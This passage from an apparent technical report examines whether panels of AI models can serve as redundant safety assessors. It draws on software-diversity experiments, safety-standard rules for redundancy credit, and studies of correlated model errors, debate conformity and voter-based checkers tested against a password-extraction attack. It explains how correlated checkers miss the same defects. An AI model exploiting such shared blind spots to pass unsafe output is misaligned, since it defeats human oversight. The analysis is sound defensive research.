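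A clean record over a million random inputs does not rule out rare failures. A program that fails on 3 inputs in a million has about a 5% chance of passing a million tests. One of the students' programs failed only twice in the original campaign, and a program with that failure rate would pass another million tests about one time in seven. Random inputs also rarely include the borderline values where several of the shared faults appeared. The thousands of clean panels are not independent of one another, because all the panels drew on the same 48 programs and the same million inputs.

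Knight and Leveson estimated that their million tests corresponded to about twenty years of operation. But American regulators expect a critical system on an airliner to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

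### From writing a program to judging one

These experiments tested people and models on writing programs, and an assessor's task differs in ways that could make joint failure more or less likely. Two faulty versions of the launch program may differ somewhere in their 241 outputs, which would reveal an error. But two assessors that both pass a dangerous design return the same verdict, "safe", even if they misunderstood the design for unrelated reasons.

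Programmers start from a specification, whereas assessors also read the finished work and often the reasoning behind it, so a plausible but mistaken justification could persuade all of them. But an assessor does not have to solve the whole problem. Testing three points that lie almost on a line would expose the circle mistake, and an assessor might think of that test without being able to write the whole program correctly.

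Joint failure is also harder to measure for AI assessors than for programs. A reference program can supply the right answer for a million inputs, but no such program exists for hazard analyses, so experts have to decide the right answer case by case.

Knight and Leveson suspected that people who construct test data are likely to make the same errors as the programmers. They cited a study of eight program versions in which Timothy Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. If AI models behave similarly, a model that would have made the circle mistake may approve it in another model's code. Neither of the 2026 experiments tested this, because the researchers judged every program by running it and did not ask any model whether a program was correct.

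## What credit do safety standards give to redundant channels?

Voting between separately written programs reduced failures in the experiments, but by much less than if the programs had failed independently, and nobody could have calculated the reduction beforehand. Engineers who certify car brakes or reactor shutdown systems still have to decide how much credit to give a second channel. Safety standards set fixed rules for how much credit a manufacturer may claim for redundancy and what it must show first. These rules cover runtime channels, and other rules cover the tools that check a system in advance.

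### General industry: one grade higher, and only once

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. The standards for cars and the process industry build on it. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, SIL 1 means it fails on between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 demands. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 means between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

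Analog Devices' *When Two Isn't Better Than One* lists two requirements for reaching a safety level besides a low calculated failure rate. The design must be free of errors, and the system must meet minimum figures for the number of hardware faults it can tolerate and the share of failures that are safe. These minimums keep engineers from relying too heavily on their own reliability calculations.

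The beta factor limits how much redundancy lowers the calculated failure rate. Engineers determine β by scoring the design on a list of questions, such as whether the channels sit in separate cabinets and whether different people maintain them. In the 2010 edition, β ranges from 0.5% to 5% for logic units, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. The earlier pair of channels, which each fail on 1% of demands, reaches only SIL 2 with β at 10%. With β at 1%, the pair fails on about 0.02% of demands, which meets SIL 3.

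The standard also adjusts β for larger groups. For three channels, the 2010 edition halves β if any one channel is enough and multiplies it by 1.5 if two must work. This partly corrects the simple beta-factor model, in which a common cause always defeats every channel. The adjustment would still overstate the reliability of a panel like the one in the earlier worked example, where three assessors share the same hard cases. All three miss a defect about 0.8 times as often as two do, rather than half as often as the adjustment assumes. The β that fits two of those assessors is 66.5%, far above the highest value the scoring can produce. IEC designed the method for hardware, and an engineer who applied it to AI models would have no evidence to support the result.

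Design faults fall under a separate measure, systematic capability (SC), a grade from 1 to 4 for how well an element's development guards against systematic faults. A SIL 3 function normally needs SC 3 elements. Kenexis' *Systematic safety integrity what you need to know* explains the exception in clause 7.4.3 of Part 2. Two elements of grade N together count as grade N + 1 if a systematic fault in one can defeat the safety function only in combination with a systematic fault in the other, provided that the elements are sufficiently independent and that a common cause failure analysis justifies this.

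Two SC 1 elements can therefore support a SIL 2 function, and two SC 2 elements a SIL 3 function. Microchip's *Rationale*, a chip maker's guide, notes that designers may take this step only once, so they cannot combine four SC 1 elements into two SC 2 pairs and then combine those pairs to reach SC 3.

The rule gives much less credit than multiplying the failure probabilities would. Two elements that each just qualify for SIL 2 fail on 1 in 100 demands, and if their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 in 10,000. The weakest SIL 3 function fails on 1 in 1,000. Systematic capability is not a probability, so the comparison is rough, but the rule in effect credits the second element with reducing failures by about a factor of ten. That would be too much credit for the assessors in the worked example, where adding the second one cut missed defects only from 10% to 6.8%. The rule is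 safe only if the independence condition excludes pairs like this one.

Two units of the same model clearly fail the condition. Two different programs are harder to judge, and the standard offers no formula for doing so. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), a survey from the British defence laboratory Dstl, cites Part 3's annex on software techniques. The annex acknowledges that so many factors affect systematic capability that no algorithm for combining the techniques would be correct for every application.

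IEC 61511, the process industry standard, contains the same N + 1 rule in clause 11.5.2.5, as quoted in Ricque's 2013 post to a safety engineers' mailing list, *HFT and systematic capability in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511*. Plants also claim credit for whole layers of protection, such as an alarm, a shutdown system and a relief valve, but the condition for layers is stricter. According to Rausand's teaching slides, a layer is independent only if engineers can demonstrate that it has no potential for common cause failure with any other layer they claim.

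A SIL 4 system must tolerate at least one hardware fault, so it needs more than one channel. A single chip is ruled out because, according to a note in Part 2 quoted in Microchip's *System Design Approach*, engineers do not yet know enough to consider and counter every effect that might defeat it.

These rules come from the second edition (2010), which remains in force. Voting on the new Part 2, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, but its listing still showed it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition. The new Part 2 distinguishes more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability its elements achieve, and adds requirements on common cause failures. IEC's draft of Part 6 (2025) adds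 ways to estimate β for circuit boards and complex semiconductors, but its method still covers only hardware-related common causes.

### Cars: splitting one requirement into two

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. The grade depends on how badly a malfunction could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how well the driver could control it. Unintended full braking on a motorway would rate higher than a failed reversing light.

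Part 9 of the standard allows engineers to split a requirement, which is called ASIL decomposition. Sari and Reuss (2019) explain in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* that each new requirement must be able to achieve the safety goal without the other, and that the engineers must assign the requirements to sufficiently independent elements. The engineers may then develop each element to a lower ASIL. If the elements turn out not to be independent enough, both requirements go back to the original ASIL and the manufacturer gets no credit for having two channels.

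An ASIL D requirement, for example, can become two requirements at ASIL B, or one at C and one at A, or one at D and one developed under ordinary quality management. If A to D count as 1 to 4 and ordinary quality management as 0, the new levels always add up to the original. Two B elements can therefore meet a requirement two grades higher, while IEC 61508 gives a pair only one grade. The two scales do not correspond step by step, so this difference does not mean that the car standard gives twice as much credit.

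D'Ambrosio and Debouk (2013), who took part in drafting the standard, explain in *ASIL Decomposition* that the method addresses systematic failures and does not lower the requirements for random hardware failures. The focus on systematic failures is also why the standard warns against relying on duplicated devices or software, which share their design faults. A manufacturer that wants a lower ASIL for identical elements has to show by analysis that they are sufficiently independent or that a shared fault would leave the car in a safe state.

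D'Ambrosio and Debouk found that companies did not always apply decomposition as intended. The method starts with a requirement and divides it, but some designers instead combined components that already had an ASIL to reach a target. A team that picks three AI models for their good individual scores and adds up the credit would be doing much the same. Individual grades do not show which failures the components share.

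Analysis of dependent failures checks for sharing between the elements. The 2018 edition of ISO's *Road vehicles*, Part 9, has a separate clause on this analysis and an annex with a framework for finding such failures. They include failures with a common cause, such as a power supply that feeds both elements, and cascades, in which one element fails and brings down the other. ISO marked this edition for revision in July 2024.

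In automated driving, redundant channels can also fail together when nothing is broken. Two cameras can work as designed and both miss a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers call this a problem with the safety of the intended functionality, and Sari and Reuss propose extending the analysis of dependent failures to cover it for cameras, radar, laser scanners and the algorithms that interpret their signals. This is closer to how AI assessors fail together than the loss of a shared power supply is, because an AI model that overlooks a hazard has usually not malfunctioned in any way a diagnostic check could detect.

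### Aviation: less rigour for items that back each other up

Aircraft developers follow ARP4754, a recommended practice published by the engineering association SAE, when they decide how rigorously to develop each function and item. The grades, called development assurance levels, run from A for the most serious consequences to E for none. SAE issued the current revision, ARP4754B, in December 2023. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, gives a simplified version of the options in the previous revision:

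| Worst result of failure | One item alone | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One at A, others no lower than C | Two at B |
| Hazardous | B | One at B, others no lower than D | Two at C |
| Major | C | One at C | Two at D |

The options apply when a failure condition can occur only if several independent members fail together. Each remaining member gets the level required for the worst effect it could cause by itself. If a backup computer could cause a hazardous failure alone, such as by moving a control surface when it should not, the developer cannot lower its level to C just because the main computer is at A.

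The credit in this table reduces the required development work. It does not assign a failure probability to two items at level B, and the aircraft must still meet the same numerical targets for catastrophic failures.

ARP4754 distinguishes functional independence from item independence. Functions are independent if they have different requirements, so that one mistaken requirement is unlikely to affect both. Items are independent if different designs or development processes make a common error unlikely. The 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote from one specification could have at most item independence. With item independence alone, developers can lower the levels of the separate items, but they must still develop the function, including its requirements, at the higher level.

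For software, DO-178C gives even less credit. Ashmore and colleagues summarise its position on dissimilar versions of a program. Any process developers complete before the versions diverge, such as writing the requirements, can still introduce a common error. It is usually impossible to measure the degree of dissimilarity or the protection it gives. Developers therefore normally use dissimilar software to supplement the other DO-178C activities.

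European regulators accept DO-178C as a way to show compliance. Under EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, an applicant that uses it should satisfy every objective for the software's assigned level and produce the evidence. Read together, the two documents allow redundancy to count at one point only. Independence in the aircraft's architecture may lower the level that the developer assigns to an item. Once the level is fixed, the existence of a second version does not excuse the first from any test or review. (An applicant can propose another route, but EASA has to approve it as equally safe.)

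Ashmore and colleagues give recent examples of redundant channels that ran identical software and failed together. On 14 June 2020, an Airbus A330 landing at Taipei lost all three of its primary flight control computers almost simultaneously at touchdown, leaving it without ground spoilers, thrust reversers or automatic brakes. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles with no other known event of this type, so a long service record had not shown that the three computers would fail separately. In another case, a latent fault shut down the primary flight-data server at NATS, the British air traffic control company. The standby server ran identical software and shut down too, which affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers.

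### American nuclear plants: assume that the shared failure happens

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most detailed public guidance on shared software faults. Its reviewers use *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), now in its ninth revision, to assess how digital control systems address common cause failures from hidden design defects in active hardware or software. According to the NRC, traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely such a failure is, but engineers can work out its consequences. The guidance is not law, but an applicant that departs from it must explain why its alternative is acceptable.

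An applicant can first try to rule a common cause failure out. If it relies on diversity inside the system, it must satisfy five conditions:

- Each diverse part can achieve the safety function independently.
- The parts do not rely on common components and are not vulnerable to the same common cause failures.
- They share no power supply, memory, communications link or other resource whose failure could defeat the safety function, and no engineering or maintenance tool whose failure could affect them all.
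- Each part is reliable and available in the plant conditions in which it has to work.
- Periodic checks confirm that each part still works.

The third condition would be hard for many AI panels to meet. Two models from different companies may still receive their documents through the same search tool or the same program that converts drawings into text. If that program omits a line from a hazard record, neither model receives it.

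Applicants can also rule the failure out by testing, but only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every transition between operating modes. A device with ten on-off inputs has 1,024 input combinations, and one with 60 has more than a billion billion, without counting sequences. The NRC accepts that only relatively simple designs can be tested fully, and an AI model that reads free text is far too complex to be one of them. Only systems of lower safety significance can use a less rigorous route, which weighs design features, development quality and operating experience.

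If the applicant cannot rule out the common cause failure, it can provide a diverse backup. This may be a separate system that shuts down the reactor. It may also be an operator who acts by hand, if there is enough time and a human-factors evaluation shows that the action is feasible and reliable. The backup does not have to perform the same function or meet the full standard for safety equipment, but the applicant must document why the same failure is unlikely to affect it.

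Applicants may also show that the plant could withstand the failure. The resulting radiation dose must not exceed 10% of the guideline dose for disturbances that operators expect during a plant's life, or the full guideline dose for rarer accidents. This calculation includes no credit for redundancy, because it starts from the assumption that the shared failure has occurred.

The last route is a risk calculation, and its simplest version sets the probability of the common cause failure to 1. The failure does not count as significant if it adds less than one in a million per year to the frequency of core damage, and less than one in ten million per year to the frequency of a large early release. Suppose that a fault requiring the protection system occurs once in 100 years, and that core damage follows only if the protection system and a separate backup both fail. With the protection system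 assumed to fail, the added frequency is

0.01 × 1 × (the backup's probability of failure).

For the result to stay below one in a million, the backup must fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. The formula does not include the number of redundant channels inside the protection system. An applicant may use a probability below 1, but it must have a technical basis for the value and examine how much the result depends on it.

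The NRC does not replace these judgements with a diversity score. An earlier report for the commission, NUREG/CR-7007, contains a method for measuring a system's diversity, but the 2024 guidance warns reviewers that nobody has benchmarked the method and that it should not be the sole basis for accepting a design.

Common cause failures can also make equipment act when it should not. The NRC asks for an analysis of these false actuations, and notes that a partial response can be worse than none. If one division of an emergency cooling system starts by mistake and the displays wrongly show success, operators may take longer to understand the situation than if no signal had been sent.

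### British nuclear plants: a ceiling on the claim

Britain's nuclear regulator accepts numerical claims for computer-based systems but limits them. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, starts from a very low figure. Without a robust justification, a computer-based system should claim no better than about three failures in ten demands. To claim more, the operator has to show that the developers produced the system to a high standard and that independent specialists then examined the finished product. The claim also depends on the system's safety class:

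| Safety class | Initially acceptable claim, failures on demand | Limit if the assessment criteria are met |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands for a single computer-based safety system, however many redundant channels it contains. ONR considers any improvement from running copies of the same program limited and hard to prove. The limit reflects its judgement of current techniques, and it leaves open that better software engineering could one day justify a lower figure.

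A plant that needs more protection than this has to combine different systems. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, the reactor protection was allowed to fail on no more than 1 in 10 million demands. The designers typically divided this into 1 in 1,000 for the primary protection system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary, and multiplied the two. They justified multiplying them by claiming that the secondary system was simple hardware, with no complex software that could fail on the same demands as the primary.

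ONR says it "remains an open question" whether anyone can demonstrate that two complex computer systems are independent enough to multiply their claimed failure probabilities. This is the practical consequence of Eckhardt and Lee's result about difficult inputs. ONR therefore expects the secondary system to be simple hardware where a failure could release large amounts of radioactive material and the plant needs a failure probability below 1 in 10,000.

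Two diverse computer systems may still be acceptable as a special case. The operator must examine all relevant technical issues and precedents, obtain an independent assessment of everything that could make both systems fail, and review the case periodically. If the claim depends on software diversity, the systems should differ in programming languages, support software, design and staff. Anything the two systems have in common should reduce the claim.

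ONR is also wary of adding up many weak claims. Suppose three minor computer systems could each interrupt the same accident, and the operator claims that each fails on 3 in 10 demands. Multiplying these rates gives a combined failure rate of 2.7 in 100, but ONR's guide limits the combined credit to about 1 in 10. An operator that wants more may have to justify each system as a full safety system. This rule fits a panel of moderately reliable AI assessors better than any other in these standards, because it stops an operator from combining many minor checks to claim a low failure rate that nobody has tested.

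The ceiling is crude because it sets the same limit for four copies of one program as for four carefully separated programs inside one system, although the experiments with separately written software suggest that the separated programs would fail together less often. Unlike a calculated β, though, the ceiling still holds when an engineer's estimate of independence is badly wrong.

### How the rules compare

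| Rule | Credit for a second channel | Limit | If independence is not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, hardware failures | A lower failure probability | The scored β | A higher β and less credit |
| IEC 61508, design faults | One grade of systematic capability | One step, used once | No higher grade |
| ISO 26262 | Lower ASILs for the two elements | The levels must add up to the original | Both keep the original ASIL |
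| ARP4754 | Lower development levels | Two at B, or one at A and one at C, for catastrophic failures | The level for a single item applies |
| DO-178C | Additional protection, with no objective waived | Not measured | No change, since no credit was given |
| NRC | The shared failure drops out of the analysis | All five conditions for diversity must hold | The applicant must address the failure by another route |
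| ONR | A numerical claim | 1 in 10,000 for one computer-based system | The claims cannot be multiplied |

Standards give redundancy numerical credit mainly against physical failures, because engineers have decades of data on how pumps, valves and relays fail. For design faults, most of the standards change a grade or a development requirement instead. ONR does put numbers on software, but it wants them to be based mainly on how the developers built and checked the system, with statistical tests as supporting evidence.

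Whoever wants the credit, whether manufacturer, applicant or plant operator, must show that the channels are independent. The regulator can refuse credit without finding a shared fault. The independence required ranges from "sufficient" in IEC 61508 to no potential for common cause failure between protective layers. None of the rules for design faults sets a maximum error correlation or joint failure rate that a pair of channels must meet in a test. According to Ashmore and colleagues, however, one criterion in MIL-HDBK-516C, an American military handbook on airworthiness, specifies a common mode failure probability of one in a billion, or another figure set by the buyer. The handbook's method for verifying this is fault tree and hazard analysis, and no test could confirm such a low rate.

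Suppose that two different computer-based channels each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands, and that either can stop an accident. Multiplication gives a joint failure on 1 in a million demands. With β at 10%, the hardware calculation in IEC 61508 gives about 1 in 10,000. If both channels have SC 2 and are sufficiently independent, the pair can support SIL 3, whose strictest figure is also 1 in 10,000. ONR would normally expect a simple hardware system before it accepted anything better than 1 in 10,000. These three figures agree partly by coincidence, because of the numbers chosen for the example, but each is a hundred times higher than the result of multiplication. Instead of starting from the 1 in 1,000 figure, the NRC would ask whether the applicant had ruled out a shared defect and, if not, what would happen to the plant when both channels failed.

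## What does a second copy of the same model add to a single agent?

Safety standards give duplicated software little or no credit. But copies of an AI model do not always give the same answer, so a second copy may catch a defect that the first missed. Shared-model redundancy means using several copies of one model as assessors, perhaps with different prompts or roles. How much it helps depends on how much of the model's error changes from run to run.

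### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Two models might each miss 10 of 100 defects in a typical run. If one alarm is enough to catch a defect and model A misses at random in each run, three runs together miss an average of 1 defect in 1,000. Model B misses the same 10 defects every time, so additional runs don't catch any of them.

Most models have errors of both kinds. Suppose a model always misses 5 of 100 defects and, on each run, has a 5.3% chance of missing each of the other 95. One run misses 10% of all defects on average, two runs together miss 5.3%, and three miss 5.01%. The second copy provides nearly all the benefit of adding copies, because no number of copies can reduce the miss rate below 5%.

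A model may make some mistakes often but not on every run. If it misses a certain defect on 60% of its runs, the any-flag rule with ten runs misses it only 0.6% of the time, but a majority vote of eleven runs misses it 75% of the time.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures the two kinds of error by splitting a model's total error into squared bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. The researchers collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers in a group, and bias stayed the same. For example, if squared bias is 0.04 and variance is 0.06, averaging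 four answers cuts the total error from 0.10 to 0.055, but averaging more answers can never bring it below 0.04.

Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer, so repeated runs may help most with long analyses. Hägele and colleagues add that averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it usually cannot undo a step and try again. An assessor avoids this problem because it can be rerun on the same hazard analysis.

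### How often current models repeat a mistake

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four similar ones, and each model answered every question six times. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The paper also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

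The published scores for single questions also show how much repeated runs could correct. The rates here are in per cent:

| Model | One run is wrong | At least one of four runs is wrong | All four runs are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.7 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6 | 8.5 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3 | 47.4 | 16.4 |

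If four runs of GPT-6.2 Astra failed independently, they would all be wrong on about one question in four million. They were all wrong on 2.1% of questions, almost as often as a single run. GPT-6.2 Sol was less accurate in a single run, but its errors varied more from run to run, so four runs of Sol were all wrong slightly less often than four runs of Astra. That difference is within the margin of error, but the best model for a single run may still not be the best choice for several.

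These rates would not apply to safety work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and longer reasoning helped least with those errors.

A repeated mistake often depended on small details of a question. Among the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families of four related questions with any failure, the model had trouble with only one question and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. Giving the second copy the same question in a different form might therefore help more than repeating it unchanged. The experiment didn't test this, because the related questions differed in content and sometimes in their answers.

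### Two copies on the same mission

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested directly whether sharing a model makes two agents fail together. They fixed their main hypotheses and sample sizes before collecting data. In each of 18,000 missions, one agent did part of a retail or financial task and handed it to another. The tasks included applying a refund policy, enforcing a limit on promotions and screening names against a watchlist. An ordinary program, not an AI model, scored the results.

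The first agent always ran on mistral-small-24b, a small model from the company Mistral. The second ran on the same model in 6,000 missions, on another Mistral model in 6,000 and on a Google model in the rest:

| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail, when either does | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-small-24b (a copy) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 90.0% | 784 |
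| ministral-8b (same vendor) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 73.6% | 131 |
| gemma-3-12b (different vendor) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 79.4% | 107 |

The two copies failed together on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected for two independent agents with the same individual failure rates. The copies' error correlation φ was 0.92, so by the Kish formula the pair was equivalent to 1.04 independent votes.

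The odds ratio divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It is 1 if the agents are independent. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the ratio substantially. Choosing that model from a different vendor had no clear further effect, although Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted one.

In a handoff, the first agent's mistake can mislead the second, so both can fail even if they share no weakness. The researchers therefore ran smaller tests in which the agents worked separately. Both copies still failed on about 83% of the missions where at least one did.

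Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against comparing pairs by measures that depend on how often each agent fails. The second Mistral model, ministral-8b, was weaker than Google's gemma-3-12b and failed alone on 757 missions, against 225. This lowers its overlap in the fifth column of the table, so the figures there (73.6% against 79.4%) do not show that it is the better second agent. The first agent failed on 39.3% of missions and ministral-8b on 50.8%, so their overlap could not have exceeded 77% even if ministral-8b had failed every time the first agent did. The error correlation φ also depends on failure rates, but the odds ratio does not change merely because one agent fails more often.

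A safety case needs the rate at which both models fail together, because a low odds ratio, like a low error correlation, is not enough to make a pair safe. The failures of the two Mistral models were less strongly associated than those of the two copies, but the two Mistral models failed together slightly more often because the second was worse. This small difference is only approximate because the missions differed between the groups.

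The 90% figure comes from a small model that failed nearly four missions in ten and was run at a setting that allowed little randomness in its answers. Current models vary widely in how often their runs fail together. In the Kelly experiment, when at least one of four runs was wrong, all four were wrong about 84% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra but 38% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

### New prompts and new roles

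Wording each copy's instructions differently may not stop the copies from agreeing on a wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed work by 53 members of a graduate computing course, who each wrote their own prompts and asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models every assigned question 50 times. In 77% of cases on the GPQA science questions, gpt-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its runs. In those cases, the repeated answer was wrong 48% of the time.

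On 28% of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 was consistently wrong for every participant who tried them, whatever prompt they had written, though most questions had only two or three participants and gpt-4.1 is an old model. Asking the smaller gpt-4.1-mini to reason step by step reduced the share of wrong answers among those with at least 80% agreement from 39% to 28%. That supports giving a single assessor better instructions rather than mixing several prompts. In the earlier study of programming-contest problems, mixing prompt styles made almost no difference to how well a panel voted.

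Roles may help more when they come with different information. In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), the agents of a failed system, such as a twelve-agent trading team, had to work out which component caused the failure. Each agent reviewed its own part in the events and then voted privately. In all nine combinations of model and test set, the votes identified the cause more accurately than a single AI evaluator reading the whole record, by up to 50 percentage points. The agents also had different information and used more model calls than the evaluator, so the result does not show what a role prompt adds by itself.

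### When identical checkers can make errors rare

The best case for copies comes from Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. One model proposes an output, and n identical checkers vote on it. If fewer than k approve, the model proposes another output, and this continues until one passes. If each checker approves a certain output with probability a, that output passes with probability

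P(pass) = Σ C(n, i) aⁱ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i checkers from n.

Suppose there are 20 checkers and 16 must approve. A good output that each checker approves 95% of the time passes 99.7% of the time. A bad output that each checker approves 20% of the time passes about once in 70 million attempts. But if a bad output is convincing enough that each checker approves it 90% of the time, it passes 96% of the time.

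Watts and Sokol proved that a team can make bad outputs as rare as it wants if the output with the highest approval rate is safe. The team adds checkers and sets the required share of approvals just below that output's approval rate, and the failure rate then falls exponentially as the cost rises. This works even if the checkers are not very accurate and most of the proposed outputs are bad.

Two tests used older OpenAI models. In one, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a maths problem, and the model gave some wrong answer in 62% of its replies. Six checkers reduced this to 15.6% of approved replies. In the other, an attacker tried to extract a password from a customer service chatbot, and six checkers cut the failure rate from 22% to 3.2%. (The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but its main formula reproduces the predicted rates only with three.)

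Watts and Sokol estimate from the same data that the system could reach one failure in a trillion at 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer in the maths test, and 160 times in the password test. They extrapolate from only 62 bad replies in the maths test and 11 in the password test. A bad reply that the model produces once in a thousand attempts, and that every checker approves, would probably not have appeared in either sample.

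The tests also used only one maths problem and one attack. The condition held for the replies sampled there, but a real assessor handles many tasks, and the condition has to hold for each. If the checkers approve a wrong answer more often than any right one on one question in 100, extra checkers make failure on that question nearly certain, and the overall failure rate levels off at about 1%. Ding's results suggest such questions may be common for some models. He studied answering rather than checking, but a model that gives the same wrong answer in most of its runs may well approve it too. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the condition when there are so many possible outputs, and they recommend testing each high-stakes application separately.

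### One agent or several at equal cost

Several agents cost more than one, so a fair comparison gives the single agent the same budget. In a debate, each agent answers, reads the others' answers and revises its own. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many separate answers the same number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, would buy. For K agents and T rounds, it is

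KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r is the share of a separate run's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. Five agents debating for three rounds make 15 calls, but if r is 0.2 they use as many tokens as 23 separate answers, because they also read one another's messages.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies. Several agents had beaten a single answer from one agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single agent could answer repeatedly and vote among its answers. Across all comparisons with repeated answers or a matched budget, the groups of agents scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than the single agent. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so this average doesn't describe the whole field.

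His own experiment had five copies of the small model llama3.1:8b debate 250 exam questions for three rounds. They were right 56.7% of the time, compared with an estimated 58.1% for a vote among separate answers using the same number of tokens. The difference is well within the margin of error, which also includes a debate advantage of up to 3.5 points.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) reports a similar result on questions that require combining several facts. One agent matched or beat several when the reasoning budgets were equal. Their theory predicts that several agents become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of the material it is given, as might happen with a very long safety file.

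Dividing the evidence among agents can reduce accuracy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies different parts of the evidence for a four-way choice. After debating, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A single copy that saw all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time.

### When debate corrects errors and when it spreads them

In each round of a debate, some wrong agents change to the right answer and some right agents change to a wrong one. Call the probabilities of these changes c and w. If they stay constant, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that average accuracy moves towards

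p* = c / (c + w).

With c at 0.3 and w at 0.1, p* is 75%. Agents that start at 60% accuracy rise to 66% after one round, but those that start at 90% fall to 84%. Debate therefore helps agents that start below p* and harms those that start above it. An outside check that reliably rejects changes for the worse, such as running a program's tests, pushes p* towards 100%, but hazard analyses rarely have such a check.

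The formula assumes that an agent is equally likely to change its answer no matter how many others disagree. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found strong conformity instead. They had ten copies of a small model debate difficult maths and general-knowledge questions for three rounds. Depending on the model and test, agents adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time, and other agents' reasoning disrupted up to 70% of answers that had been correct. This conformity corrects the few copies that are wrong when most start out right, but when most share a mistake, it also brings into line the one copy whose disagreement would have signalled a problem.

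Copies consistently balanced accuracy and cost better when they reviewed their own answers alone than when they debated. Final votes also discarded correct answers that some agents had given, leaving accuracy up to 32.3 points below the best achievable. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found that agents investigating failures tended to blame the same component, often the wrong one, when they read one another's assessments before voting. Letting the agents question each other did not restore the lost accuracy.

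For a safety panel, the loss of disagreement may matter more than the change in average accuracy. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's exam experiment, all five agents ended on the same wrong answer for 16.4% of questions after debating, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. Under the any-flag rule, no agent would stop the work in those cases. A team that wants its copies to debate can record each verdict before the discussion starts, which adds no computation. In that experiment, voting on the first-round answers alone would have used 78% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

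## How often do different AI models make the same mistake?

Copies of one model often repeat each other's errors, so a team may prefer a panel of models from different companies. Researchers have measured both how often two models give the same wrong answer and how often they are wrong on the same item. The first measure matters when the models choose among many possible answers, because wrong answers that differ rarely win a vote. When the verdict is only "safe" or "unsafe", two models that are both wrong must give the same answer, so a safety case needs the second measure.

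### Matching wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford University. It measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both were wrong. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, this happened 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if the models had picked at random among the wrong options. On Helm, it happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks.

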